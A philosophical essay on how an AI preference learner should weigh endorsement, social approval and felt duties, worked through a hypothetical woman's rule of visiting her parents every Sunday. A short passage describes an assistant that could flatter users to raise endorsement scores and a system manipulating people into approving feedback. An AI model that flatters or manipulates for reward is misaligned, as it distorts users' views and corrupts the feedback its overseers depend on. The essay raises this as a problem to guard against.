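### Two orders, two Leilas

Suppose that Leila in version C finally thinks the rule over, taking into account every relevant fact about how her family instilled it and what her parents' old age will be like.

In one order, she starts with her upbringing. She remembers the silence after her uncle missed a Sunday, and concludes that the rule was a way of controlling the family. Then she thinks about her parents growing old. She resolves to help whenever they need her, but doesn't see why this should make her feel bound to every Sunday, so she drops the rule.

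In the other order, she starts by thinking about her parents' old age. She pictures her father at eighty-five and decides that she wants to be there every week while she still can. Then she remembers how she learned the rule, thinks her parents taught her something true in a clumsy way, and adopts the rule as her own.

To see what produces the difference, suppose her support for the rule starts at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. While she is undecided, either line of thought moves her by 4 points. Once she has taken a side, the opposing one moves her by only 1 point, because she interprets it in light of her conclusion.

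| What she considers first | Start | After the first thought | After the second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Her upbringing** | 5 | 1 | 2 | Drops the rule |
| **Her parents' old age** | 5 | 9 | 8 | Makes it her own |

If each thought always moved her by 4, she would end at 5 in both orders. The order matters because the first thought changes how far the second moves her.

Both Leilas end up with the same information, so asking for more won't help us choose between them. Carlsmith argues that even a person who eventually learned everything could end up with quite different values depending on which book they read first. We also can't average out the effect of order, as in the ice-cream test. Varying the order of the flavours works there because toothpaste distorts a taste that the ice cream has anyway. The average of Leila's 2 and 8 is 5, which describes someone who hasn't made up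 her mind, and neither order produces that result.

### No neutral referee

Carlsmith considers three ways of picking out the right procedure. One is to find a standard that doesn't depend on the person's attitudes. Full information is the best candidate, and both Leilas have it. Further requirements, such as calm, empathy or a vivid imagination, would need their own justification, and he doubts the facts alone could provide it.

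Another option is to let Leila's present attitudes decide, by asking which order of reflection she trusts. She may not trust either more than the other, or her answer may change from day to day. Relying on her answer would also mean that she could never be wrong about how to reflect. Franklin and colleagues point out that the usual conditions for idealized preferences, such as information, time and freedom from pressure, are themselves meta-preferences, and that some people may feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Leila might trust what she felt beside her father's hospital bed more than anything she could work out on a quiet day.

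The last option is to ask which procedure she would choose after ideal reflection. This is circular, because her answer depends on which reflection she has been through. The Leila who dropped the rule is glad she started by thinking about her upbringing, since otherwise she would have mistaken her guilt for concern for her parents. The Leila who kept it is glad she started with her parents' old age, since otherwise she would have missed those years with them out of resentment. Carlsmith says of this kind of approval that "self-ratification is too cheap". Even a brainwashed person can be grateful for the process that changed their views.

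One reply is that most paths of reflection may lead to the same conclusions. This is plausible for many duties, and it is hard to think of an order of reflection that would persuade the nurse to leave before the handover. Another is that perhaps we should tolerate some vagueness, since ideal selves can agree on a lot despite many disagreements. Carlsmith, for example, is fairly confident that none of his plausible ideal selves would devote his resources to eating bricks.

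A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defended idealization as a heuristic. People could improve themselves in "little baby steps", approving each step before they take it and starting with the most obvious problems. Carlsmith agreed that this version was reasonable to defer to. It would help Leila to think about the rule when she is rested and nobody is waiting for an answer. But the commenter granted that even simple steps involve value judgements, and one of the earliest is what to think about first. Another commenter wondered whether idealization might be a placeholder until people understand what morality really is. Carlsmith had once thought something similar, but had come to doubt that "just do your idealization procedure" is definite enough to rely on.

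Carlsmith suggests treating ideal selves as advisers whom a person may follow or not. If Leila learned that she could end up on either path, she would know something important about herself, but she would still have to choose. Her choice would partly determine what kind of daughter she became, so an assistant would be wrong to tell her that it had discovered which kind she already was.

### What a learner could report

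Yudkowsky defined three quantities for assessing a person's extrapolated wish, though he described them as makeshift. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is. Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as it would if Leila regretted both every Sunday at home and every visit. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as she is now. Leila's two conclusions have a large spread, but the distance to each is short because she could easily understand either.

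Yudkowsky thought that a helpful person should extrapolate a friend's wishes only as far as the friend would readily agree, because people aren't good enough at extrapolating and are too inclined to interfere in other people's lives in order to help them. He thought that a superintelligent system would need different precautions, but an assistant that plans weekends is more like the helpful person. If it predicts that Leila would give up the rule after years of study, but she has heard its reasons and disagrees, it shouldn't report that she wants to give up the rule.

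A percentage alone is not enough to report spread. Suppose a learner simulates Leila's reflection many times, and she keeps the rule in half of the runs. The learner may not know her very well. She might keep the rule whatever order her reflection took, or drop it whatever the order, and a few more conversations could settle which. Or the learner may know her very well and the result may depend on the order, in which case no further facts about her present views would move the figure away from one half. In either case, the figure doesn't mean that Leila half endorses the rule. Yudkowsky's definition of spread covers both situations, so a report should specify which one it describes.

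The learner could also report what the paths have in common. In both orders, Leila would drive to her father at once if he fell ill, and she wants to go on seeing her parents. The paths differ on whether she should feel bound to go every week, and her conclusion depends on whether she thinks first about her upbringing or about their old age. This is more useful than a score of 5, and Leila could check it against her sense of herself.

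Yudkowsky wanted the system to leave options open where people's paths diverge, and to require much more agreement before steering people towards a specific outcome than before warning them away from one. By that standard, the learner has enough evidence to warn Leila against cutting off contact with her parents, but not enough to recommend that she either block out every Sunday for the next ten years or abandon the rule.

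A real conversation with an assistant could also send her down either simulated path. Opening with "Where did you learn that you have to go?" starts her on one, and opening with "How are your parents getting on?" starts her on the other. The assistant's report should therefore include what it asked her and in what order.

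## Whether endorsement is independent of social approval

Leila's parents approve of daughters who visit, and approve even more of daughters who are glad to. Some of her friends may admire people who have stopped living by their families' rules. If she endorses whatever one of these groups would applaud, her endorsement mainly tells the assistant whose good opinion she wants. As an argument, the worry runs like this:

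1. Endorsement can separate a person's values from the pressures on her only if it doesn't come from the same pressures.
2. It largely does come from them.
3. So endorsement can't separate values from pressures.

If the argument is correct, the difference between versions A and B matters much less than it seemed to, because in both versions Leila got her guilt and her opinion of that guilt from other people.

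### An inner reward for approval

If Steven Byrnes is right that a drive for approval underlies much of what people endorse, the second premise is true of nearly everyone. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes assumes that the brain learns by reinforcement, with innate signals that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. He thinks one of these signals, which he calls Approval Reward, makes us feel good when another person seems pleased and bad when they seem displeased, and is strongest when we are paying attention to each other. The signal generalizes to people who aren't there, so imagining a friend's approval can trigger it. Byrnes thinks this probably happens thousands of times a day.

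Byrnes's Approval Reward hypothesis would explain why people follow norms in private and take pride in it, which other researchers attribute to a dedicated norm system. It would also explain most second-order desires. Byrnes argues that an imaginary agent without Approval Reward would have no reason to wish it wanted something else, because wanting a thing helps the agent get it. But people often want sweets and wish they didn't. According to Byrnes, when we think of ourselves as wanting sweets, we partly imagine how we look from outside, and this makes the thought feel good or bad. He argues that we mostly endorse desires that people we like and admire would approve of if they could see into our heads.

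He gives the example of someone who likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends love the outdoors and find reading embarrassing, she will probably think of walking as what she really wants and complain that she is addicted to her book. Among bookish friends, she would blame the walks on restlessness, even though her two motives would be the same.

Leila could likewise feel the same guilt in versions A and B and differ only in whom she admires. In version A she might look up to her mother, and in version B to a friend who moved abroad and rings home at Christmas. Her wish to be free of the rule would then be no more independent of approval than her wish to keep it, although it seems more independent because it goes against her family.

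The evidence for this hypothesis about the brain is still thin. Byrnes attributes the signal to a few groups of cells whose existence he infers. He says that second-order desires come from it "mostly (though not exclusively)". His account is still changing. An earlier essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, proposed that people often sort their motives into "urges" and "desires" in whatever way best protects their self-esteem. In June 2026 he added a note that parts of the essay confuse the brain's guess at how good a thought is with the signal it ends up using.

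*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and have thereby started the process by which norms spread. But it counts any regularity in behaviour as a norm, so its argument doesn't establish that approval changes what people endorse. Approval could get a whole village to visit its parents on Sundays without affecting what anyone thinks of the custom.

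### How to test the approval hypothesis

People's opinions of their own desires tend to resemble those of people they admire. But we also learn from people we admire, and Leila's friend may have given her good reasons to distrust the rule. To separate the effect of approval from that of reasons, researchers could tell participants that someone they admire thinks ambition is good, wait until some of them wish they were more ambitious, and then reveal that this person's view rests on a factual mistake, which the person still believes. The wish should weaken in participants who adopted the view because they trusted the person's judgement, but in those who adopted it for approval, it should last as long as the admired person holds the view.

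Researchers could also follow people whose social circle changes, such as students randomly assigned roommates. If Byrnes is right, the students' wishes about their own desires should move towards those of the roommates they come to admire, and move more than the desires themselves. Random assignment matters because people often choose companions who already agree with them.

Sociopaths provide another test, because Byrnes thinks they have little or no Approval Reward. On his account, they should rarely wish to be rid of a desire unless it interferes with something else they want. When a reader asked him how to model what sociopaths want on reflection, he first replied that he didn't know. In May 2026 he added that it makes a lot of sense in his model. That is encouraging, but it would be more convincing if he had predicted the pattern before looking at cases.

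Another reader described an informal experiment on themselves, in which they replaced the person whose approval they usually imagined with a fictional type of person they chose. Afterwards they felt proud of selfish acts, a pride they had almost never felt before, and the deaths of loved ones barely affected them. This is roughly what the hypothesis predicts, though a single anecdote proves little. It also suggests that people may be able to change what they endorse by changing whose approval they imagine.

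### Glad to serve

Feminist philosophers have argued for something like the second premise without relying on a theory of the brain. Thomas Hill's 1973 essay "Servility and Self-Respect" describes a deferential wife who wears the clothes her husband prefers, entertains the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his career. She rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She agrees that women are as capable as men but thinks a woman's proper role is to serve her family, and she is happy and proud to do it well.

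Hill's deferential wife passes every test of endorsement that Frankfurt, Watson and Bratman proposed. She wants her devotion to move her, judges it worthwhile when she is calm, and has a policy of putting her husband first. Hill still thought something was wrong, because she doesn't understand or properly value her own moral rights. If she understood them and still chose to give way for a good reason, he would not call her servile.

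In her 2000 paper "Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition", Natalie Stoljar named a reaction that many readers have to such cases. The feminist intuition is that preferences influenced by oppressive norms of femininity can't be autonomous. She argued that no test of how a person arrived at a preference captures this intuition, because someone can reflect carefully and sincerely with an oppressive norm as a starting point. We would also have to look at the norm's content.

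Other writers focus on what options people had. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour to illustrate adaptive preferences. A preference is adaptive, in Elster's sense, if someone comes to want less, without noticing, because she can't get more. One sign is that the old preference returns when the option becomes available again. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), was concerned with people who may never have wanted more. Jayamma, for example, carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala and accepted that men there earned more and got promotions that women never did. Nussbaum concluded that a society can't judge how well it treats people by asking whether they are satisfied.

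Serene Khader warned in 2011 against treating people with adaptive preferences as if they couldn't think for themselves. A woman who eats last and least may have accepted the best arrangement available to her, and may object to other parts of it. Khader therefore defines adaptive preferences without referring to autonomy, as preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that she formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that we would expect her to change if conditions improved. Khader recommends that outsiders work out with the person which of her preferences fit this description.

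Leila's case is much milder. She can support herself, and weekly lunches with her parents hardly threaten her basic flourishing. But families often expect more care from daughters than from sons, so it would help to know whether she thinks the rule applies to her brother. If she endorses it for both of them, she may have a demanding view of what children owe their parents. If she endorses it only for herself, and can't say why, she has more in common with the deferential wife.

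### Wentworth, Byrnes and Dai

In November 2025, members of the online forum LessWrong argued about how much of what people call their values is really other people's advice. *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (Wentworth, 2025) advises readers to find their own values by imagining things and noticing which ones produce yearning, a feeling Wentworth calls "yumminess". For him, these include a great night of dancing and a mathematical framework for understanding minds. By contrast, he first heard about goodness from parents, teachers, books and films, and he identifies it with the messages people spread about what others should value.

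Some of these messages, such as not stealing, help people trust each other. Others look designed to benefit whoever spreads them. He gives the example of respect for one's elders, which makes children easier to manage. Wentworth would probably be suspicious of Leila's rule. He also thinks people mostly can't choose what they yearn for, so a message that opposes their yearnings leaves them conflicted. For example, a gay man in a hostile society is still attracted to men but also feels ashamed.

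Byrnes replied that Wentworth's "values" are closer to what most people call desires, and that Wentworth had left out an important category. He illustrated this category with an example about a 12-year-old girl.

| | The girl | Leila |
|---|---|---|
| **Norms she has internalized** | She loves crop tops with giant sweatpants, having picked up the style from older teenagers and celebrities. | Version A, if she loves being a daughter who visits |
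| **Norms she has not internalized** | She rolls her eyes when her parents tell her that kindness is a virtue. | A version in which the rule never affected her |
| **Desires independent of norms** | She arranges her pillows in a way she has never told anyone about. | Her liking for an empty motorway early in the morning |

The girl would be insulted if anyone said she was only copying other people, even though she clearly got her taste from them. Leila in version B doesn't fit any row. The rule motivates her, so she can't dismiss it as the girl dismisses kindness, but she isn't enthusiastic about it either. Byrnes uses "internalized" for norms that people embrace, while Kelly also uses it for norms that people only feel bound by.

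Wentworth conceded much of this. He wrote that a style is truly part of the girl's values if it excites her on its own, even though she got it from others, but that if she mostly feels social anxiety or a longing to be liked, she values being liked rather than the style. This distinction is sensible, but if Byrnes's hypothesis is right, the girl herself will find it hard to make, because her excitement about the style may include a faint thought of older girls approving, too brief for her to notice.

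Another commenter thought yearning was the wrong test. They firmly endorse helping sick friends but find the idea of buying groceries and leaving them on a sick friend's doorstep merely annoying. A defender of Wentworth could say that the errand is only a means to the friend's recovery, which does feel good to imagine. But people often keep commitments on days when even the purpose doesn't feel good. Leila in version A may feel nothing pleasant at seven on a wet Sunday, but she would still think she should go.

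Wei Dai raised the case of a sadist who loves torturing animals and has learned from his parents and everyone else that it is wrong. On Wentworth's definitions, torture is one of the sadist's values and the prohibition is only Goodness, so he should obey it only when that lets him torture more animals in the long run. Wentworth answered that the sadist might hold back for practical reasons, such as keeping his friends. But he accepted that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, then by their own values they should do a lot of it. He thought people object to this mainly because they want their own values to be universally right.

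The sadist and Leila in version B each have a desire that conflicts with a norm they learned from other people. An assistant that discounted norms because of where they came from would release both of them from those norms, and few of us would want the sadist released. The two cases differ in what each norm protects.

Dai also mentioned communists who yearned for communism so much that they endured torture for it. Wentworth agreed that a message can become one of a person's actual values by attaching itself to her feelings. He compared this to heroin, which people have good reason to avoid. Once it has changed what they want, though, they have no particular reason of their own to change back. By this account, a family would have given its daughter a value if its efforts got her to love the Sunday rule, but not if they produced only guilt.

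Dai instead proposed treating both yearnings and moral messages as possible sources of one's real values. Working out those values might take much more philosophy. Until then, he would avoid anything that could turn out to be very bad, including suppressing a strong desire or committing what may be a moral atrocity.

Other commenters objected to Wentworth's distinction between yumminess and Goodness. One pointed out that yumminess is about how a value is experienced and Goodness is about where it came from, so contrasting them is like dividing computers into laptops and Unix machines. Another noted that Wentworth's scheme can't distinguish the gay man from a heroin addict who is ashamed of his craving, because each has a strong yearning that society condemns. In this commenter's view, the addict is right that he wants not to want heroin, but the gay man is mistaken about what he wants to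 want. That is plausible, but it means that a sincere second-order wish can be wrong, and the commenter only hinted at how to tell when it is.

Wentworth advised people to check which moral norms are useful before dropping the rest. He compared norms to Chesterton's fence, which nobody should remove before finding out why it is there. His example of what can go wrong is Albert, who discards all talk of Goodness and does whatever appeals to him in the moment. Albert cheats people and loses their trust, or spends all his money, or ends up ill or in prison. In a follow-up, *Rejecting "Goodness" Does Not Mean Hammering The Defect Button* (2025), Wentworth wrote that someone can keep the useful parts of Goodness without accepting all of it, just as someone can support laws against theft without accepting everything in the Bible. A reader, Trinley Goldenberg, asked how anyone is supposed to pick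 out the good parts.

### Why the source may not settle it

Approval can lead a person to adopt a view without being the reason she keeps it, and she may still be able to notice if the view is wrong. The first premise does not account for this possibility. For example, many children learn their multiplication tables to please a teacher, but they are still right that seven eights are fifty-six, and they can check it by counting.

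Westra and Kelly trace suspicion of social influence to what they call the inside-out ideal, the view that genuine moral action starts from a person's own character and convictions and that concern for her reputation contaminates it. They cite a study in which people preferred charitable acts without reputational motives even when those acts did less good. They also report that a related habit, judging hypocrites more harshly than people who break a norm they never preached, doesn't appear in more interdependent, non-Western cultures. The first premise may therefore seem obvious partly because of where most of its readers grew up. Westra and Kelly add that someone who truly didn't care what anyone thought of him would alarm us.

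Still, if Alice's friends had admired cruelty as much as they admired veganism, the same process might have made her cruel. A common reply is that what matters is whether an attitude responds to reasons, meaning it would change if the considerations for and against it changed. In Leila's case, we can imagine changing either the reasons or the approval while keeping the other fixed.

| What changes | If her endorsement follows reasons | If it follows approval |
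|---|---|---|
| **Her parents move in next door to her brother and have company every day, but the family still admires weekly visitors** | She thinks the weekly visit matters less | She thinks it matters as much as before |
| **Her relatives and friends start to find weekly visits childish, but her parents need her as much as ever** | She thinks it matters as much as before | She thinks it matters less |

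Most people are probably influenced by both, and the second premise says only that endorsement *largely* comes from social pressure. Suppose Leila has good reason to keep half the duties she feels. If she judged them purely on the reasons, she might endorse 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, so a duty she endorsed would have an 80% chance of being good. Now suppose that approval decides the matter 60% of the time, and that in those cases she endorses 80% of her duties whether they are good or bad. She would still endorse 80% of the good ones, but the share of bad ones she endorsed would rise to

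0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56

A duty she endorsed would then be good with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.56) ≈ 0.59, only slightly better than chance. A duty she rejected would be bad with probability 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.2) ≈ 0.69. So endorsement can help separate values from pressures, but it does so poorly when approval has this much influence. In this example, her rejections are more informative than her endorsements because they go against what the people around her want. That would not hold for Leila in version B if the people she most wanted to impress were friends who laughed at the rule.

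A defender of the argument could answer that approval also influences what people count as a reason. The deferential wife does respond to reasons, since she would no longer think they should move if her husband's new job fell through. But she gives her own friendships almost no weight, because she learned to think they matter less. To say that she responds to the wrong reasons, or weighs them wrongly, we need our own view of what she is owed. An assistant that assessed people's reasons this way would have to judge the content of their values, as Stoljar's argument implies.

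### Christman's historical test

The philosopher John Christman wanted a test of autonomy that leaves the judgement to the person herself. His 1991 version counts an attitude as autonomous if she did not resist the process that gave rise to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he asked instead whether she would feel alienated from the attitude if she reflected on how it arose. She would feel constrained by it and want to repudiate it because she could not accept it as part of her life story. Merely wishing it were a little different would not count as alienation. She must also be able to reflect without distortion, and her answer must hold up in a variety of circumstances.

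In version A, Leila might wince on learning that her mother had used silence to get the family to visit, but she would probably still agree with the duty, so the duty passes. In version B, she already believes her family drilled the rule into her, which is part of why she rejects it. If learning more of the history didn't change her mind, the rule would fail.

The same test applies to her wish to be free of the rule. Suppose she learned that she had picked up the wish from a friend who had quarrelled with his own parents and wanted others to share his resentment. If she would then feel used, the wish is no more securely hers than the guilt is. If she would still think he had a point, the wish passes. An assistant that investigated where her guilt came from, but not where the wish came from, would unintentionally favor the wish.

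The deferential wife is harder to assess. If she were told that her community raised girls to serve because it suited the men, she might feel betrayed, and her devotion would then fail the test. But Hill's description suggests that she would say her community had raised its girls well, and be grateful to her mother. Christman's condition about undistorted reflection helps only if we can show that her upbringing damaged her ability to reflect, rather than just giving her opinions we dislike. Christman accepts that a person can autonomously choose a subservient life, partly because denying it would give other people an excuse to discount what she says. Stoljar thinks that any test the wife can pass fails to identify what is wrong.

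If Byrnes is right, approval may influence this test too. Whether the wife would feel alienated could depend on how shameful the people she admires would find the story of her upbringing. Christman partly guards against this by requiring that her answer hold up in various circumstances. She could think the question over with her sisters, then with colleagues who live differently, and then alone. If her answer stays the same, it is less likely to depend on any one audience. Leila's assistant could similarly notice whether Leila defends the visits only after talking to her mother and mocks them only after an evening with friends.

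### When the assistant is part of the audience

Someone who talks to an assistant every day may start to care about its approval. If the assistant tells Leila how lovely it is that she visits so faithfully, it may help create the endorsement it then records. Congratulating her on standing up to her family could weaken that endorsement. If a developer rewarded the assistant for plans that users strongly endorse, praising users would be an easy way to improve its results.

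*Legitimate Deliberation*, a LessWrong post from the same month as the Wentworth exchange, discusses a more general form of this problem. It uses "endorsement" for a kind of trust. Alice endorses Bob's opinion about a claim X if she would adopt his probability for it on learning what it was:

P_Alice(X, given that P_Bob(X) = p) = p

The post distinguishes endorsement from legitimacy, which is the ideal of good reasoning that people aim at when they endorse something. A system that maximized endorsement alone would probably find cases in which people trust it but shouldn't. It might even manipulate people into giving feedback that approved of the manipulation. The post therefore proposes that an AI system should give no authority to feedback obtained by manipulating people or by taking control of the feedback process. It lists many possible signs of legitimate reasoning, including that nobody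 was steering the reasoning towards a particular conclusion and that people had a chance to object.

By this standard, an endorsement that Leila reached because her assistant flattered her shouldn't count, even if she was sincere. The standard is less clear about her mother's flattery, which began decades earlier and came with love.

A commenter replied that legitimacy is made up of meta-preferences, and that people have conflicting ideas of it that could lead them to different conclusions. The post is meant to describe a notion of legitimacy that is the same for everyone, and compares it to the one in another LessWrong post, "In Defense of Goodness". If such a notion exists, flattery is a bad way to win Leila's endorsement whether or not she minds. If the commenter is right, the assistant would have to ask her which influences she is willing to accept, and her answer might depend on whom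 she hoped to please.

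## Whether a duty can count without endorsement

Suppose Leila in version B has thought about the Sunday rule alone, with her family and with her friends, and always concludes that it shouldn't bind her. There is then a simple argument for ignoring it:

1. A preference learner should serve the person's values.
2. A person's values are what she endorses.
3. Leila doesn't endorse the duty to visit every Sunday.
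4. So the learner should give that duty no weight.

The argument has obvious appeal. *Morality and the Bearing of Apt Feelings on Wise Choices* (Nye, 2022) describes a woman who feels obligated not to leave an abusive partner, although she is thoroughly convinced that morality doesn't require her to stay. An assistant that treated this feeling as one of her values would help keep her there. Any reply to the argument has to let the assistant help her leave. But the argument also implies that people don't have some duties that most of us think they have whether they agree or not.

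### Duties that someone else can claim

Suppose a father stops believing that parents owe their children anything, and asks his assistant to book him a weekend away with nobody at home to look after his three-year-old. He still has to make sure someone feeds her, however carefully he has thought about it. An office worker who thinks his firm's rule about ties is silly is in a different position. If he is right that ties do nobody any good, he has little reason to wear one beyond the terms of his job.

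The father has what philosophers call a directed duty, one he owes to a particular person. If he fails, he wrongs his daughter especially, and she may one day justly resent it. The person who is owed such a duty can usually waive it, as Leila's parents do when they excuse her from a Sunday. But the person who owes it can't end it by changing their mind, just as a borrower can't cancel a loan by deciding that debts are immoral. The daughter is three, too young to release her father, so he stays bound whatever he gets her to say.

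Leila's parents will be disappointed if she stays at home, but this doesn't prove that she owes them a visit. Lovett (2025), in *The Fair Share Theory of Conventional Normativity*, asks why jumping a bus queue wrongs the people in it more than it wrongs anyone else. The philosopher Laura Valentini answers that they have the power to decide who may go in front of them. Lovett objects that a dictator could threaten to kill innocent people unless you obey his son. The son could then decide what you had to do, but you wouldn't wrong *him* by disobeying. Lovett argues instead that we owe it to people not to harm them foreseeably by acting wrongly, and queue-jumpers make the people behind them wait longer. On this account, harming someone wrongs them only if the act was already wrong, so if it isn't wrong for Leila to stay at home, she doesn't wrong her parents by disappointing them.

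### Rules that bind people who never agreed to them

Whether she may stay at home depends partly on what makes a family's rule binding. Lovett starts from collective obligations, such as a society's obligation to ensure workers earn enough. Persuasion alone is rarely enough to meet these obligations, because people favour themselves and their friends and can't keep track of what everyone else is doing. But people follow social norms readily, so the most reliable way to meet them is often to maintain a good norm. Each person should therefore do a fair share to maintain it, by following the norm and expecting others to follow it. That is why a diner should tip 20% in New York but needn't tip in Tokyo. The New Yorker has this duty even if she has never thought about tipping or dislikes the custom.

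Lovett thinks families are more complicated because our obligation to help people live by their own values is in tension with our obligation to make close family relationships possible. Chinese norms allow aunts and uncles to press an unmarried nephew to find a wife, while English norms don't. Lovett thinks both are reasonable ways to balance the two obligations, and that relatives should follow the norms of the society they live in.

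Lovett denies, however, that completely pointless rules have moral force, and would test a norm by asking what would probably replace it. If Leila's family would stop meeting without the weekly rule, the rule serves an important purpose. If they would instead settle on a visit every other week and a phone call in between, and her parents would be just as content, the rule gives her no obligation to visit weekly. Fair shares matter too. Suppose her parents do need company every Sunday, and her brother lives equally close. Each sibling's share would be twenty-six of the fifty-two visits a year, so a rule that sent only Leila would require twice her share.

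A sceptic could reply that social norms have no force of their own, and that we should tip only because servers need the money. Lovett mostly assumes that this is wrong, though he points out that need does not easily explain why New Yorkers should tip waiters who earn more than they do. Even this sceptic could think that Leila owes her parents something because they are frail, or because she promised. Neither reason depends on whether she endorses the rule, so premise 1 leaves out something that matters.

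### Sen on commitment

Serving a person's values is also easily confused with doing what is good for her. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) blamed economic theory for encouraging this confusion. Economists gave each person a single preference ordering and expected it to describe her choices, her interests, her welfare and her view of what should be done. If they define whatever she picks as what she prefers, even a "raving altruist" appears to be maximizing her own utility. Sen added that the claims of families, friends and communities lie between the claims of oneself and the claims of everyone, and don't reduce to either.

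Sen distinguished two ways of caring about others, sympathy and commitment. In sympathy, another person's welfare affects one's own, as when Leila feels happier because her father is happy. In commitment, a person acts for a reason other than her own welfare and may expect to be worse off as a result. In Peacock's *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* (2019), the test for commitment is whether the person would have made the same choice if she had expected it to be worse for her.

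Sen illustrated the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy protests, but admits that he would have taken the small one himself. The second asks why he is complaining, since he got the apple he would have chosen. If the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy, he should be content, because the other boy is enjoying the large one. His anger suggests that he would have chosen it out of commitment to a rule of politeness that he expected the other boy to follow too.

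In version A, Leila may be committed in this sense. She goes on wet Sundays when she would be happier at home, and an assistant that cared only about her welfare would wrongly cancel the trip. Version B is less clear. If she goes to avoid a miserable evening, she goes for her own sake and is not committed. But Nye argues that feeling obligated to help someone is an aversion to leaving that person, not to feeling guilty afterwards. Someone who felt this way would not want to take a pill that prevented the guilt and then leave. If Leila feels that she just can't leave her parents alone, she might go even if it made her worse off, while still rejecting the rule.

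Sen probably wouldn't call this commitment. Peacock concludes that a committed person acts on a reason, and in version B Leila doesn't think the rule gives her one. Sen's distinction therefore shows that an assistant can serve Leila without making her better off, but not that a duty she rejects should count.

### What an assistant's job requires

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace premise 1. They argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, and that a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would help people make informed choices, without trying to optimize their lives or pretending to know which option is better when the choice is hard. It would also respect other people's values. If someone wanted to hurt another person out of anger, the assistant might try to talk him out of it, and it might refuse a request to do direct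 harm. By this standard, it could turn down the father's request without first working out whether he values his daughter.

They add that developers already train models in roughly this way, although the developers call it learning preferences. The people who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge which one is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than which one they want for themselves. A rater who marks down an answer that would help the father slip away may have no personal stake in how he spends his weekend. Her judgement is evidence about a standard, which the model learns to approximate.

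This is a better account of the assistant's job than premise 1, but someone has to decide what the role requires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate the norms, and they warn that a majority of raters may be insensitive to some harms. One remedy they discuss is choosing raters from the people most affected. For assistants that plan family visits, these raters would include lonely parents and daughters who do most of the caregiving, and the two groups might disagree about Leila.

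### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* contains a well-known problem for premise 2. Huck, a white boy from a slave-owning town, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes he is robbing Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never harmed him. His conscience torments him until he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell them the truth but can't get the words out, and says the man is white. Afterwards he blames himself for being too weak to do right.

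On Watson's account and Frankfurt's early one, Huck endorses the duty to turn Jim in, not the sympathy that stopped him. A learner that served only what Huck endorsed would have helped him turn Jim in.

Philosophers disagree about what Huckleberry Finn's case shows. In "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974), Jonathan Bennett held that Huck had good sympathies and a bad morality. He treated sympathy as a feeling rather than a moral judgement, and advised people to check their principles against such feelings. But he didn't think feelings should always override principles, since sympathy can also make it hard to hold a frightened child still for an injection.

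Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). Huck has come to see Jim as a person with hopes and fears like his own, although he never draws the moral conclusion. In Arpaly's view, this is why he can't betray Jim, so he does the right thing for the right reason while believing it is wrong. A learner that followed Bennett would treat Huck's sympathy as a reason to question his principles. One that followed Arpaly could count Jim's freedom among the things Huck already cares about, even though Huck would deny that it should guide him.

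Neither reading supports trusting guilt. Huck's guilt was on the side of slavery, as the comparison with Leila makes clear.

| | Considered judgement | Guilt | Sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Huck** | Turn Jim in | Turn Jim in | Protect Jim |
| **Leila, version B** | No duty to go every week | Go every week | Make sure her father isn't lonely |

Huck's sympathy was right even though he didn't endorse it, and the duty he felt was wrong. If Leila had argued herself out of caring whether her father was lonely, Huck's case would be a reason for her assistant not to accept her conclusion too quickly. But his case is no reason to give weight to her guilt about Sundays.

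The story also bears on premise 1. If Huck had felt no sympathy, an assistant should still have refused to help him betray Jim, because Jim's claim to freedom didn't depend on anything in Huck's mind. Following the norms that white people in Huck's town accepted for a good servant or assistant wouldn't have been enough either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal gives a better answer only because it would have required Jim's agreement too.

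### What exactly Leila rejects

Premise 3 is true in version B, but "doesn't endorse" can mean that someone has rejected a duty or has never considered it. People learn many of their norms as young children, before they can assess them. Lovett notes that sustained thought about ethics tends to produce disagreement, whereas people in the same society mostly agree about queuing or tipping. They probably picked up these norms much as they picked up their language.

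A learner that discarded every duty a person had never thought through would therefore discard most ordinary decency, along with the Sunday visits in version C. The argument is plausible only for duties that people have considered and rejected.

Even in version B, Leila rejects only the weekly rule and the guilt behind it, not her concern for her parents. An assistant that recorded "family obligations: not endorsed" would have drawn a much broader conclusion than she did.

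### Leaving some preferences out

The best support for the argument comes from philosophers who would filter preferences before anyone acts on them. Robert Goodin called this "laundering preferences" in a 1986 essay of that name. One of his reasons is that people have preferences about their own preferences. If someone wishes she didn't have a desire, we may respect her more by ignoring it than by satisfying it. Goodin also distinguished filtering the preferences that go into a decision from merely blocking certain results. If a town council counts its residents' racist wishes but forbids outright segregation, those wishes can still affect where it builds the next park.

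The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi also excluded some preferences, in an essay in Sen and Williams's 1982 anthology *Utilitarianism and Beyond*. He wanted society to satisfy people's preferences, but not those based on sadism, envy or malice. He thought that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill can't oblige us to help one person hurt another for pleasure. In his view, the sadist remains a member of the moral community, but his hostile preferences don't count. Harsanyi also relied on idealized preferences instead of what people want now.

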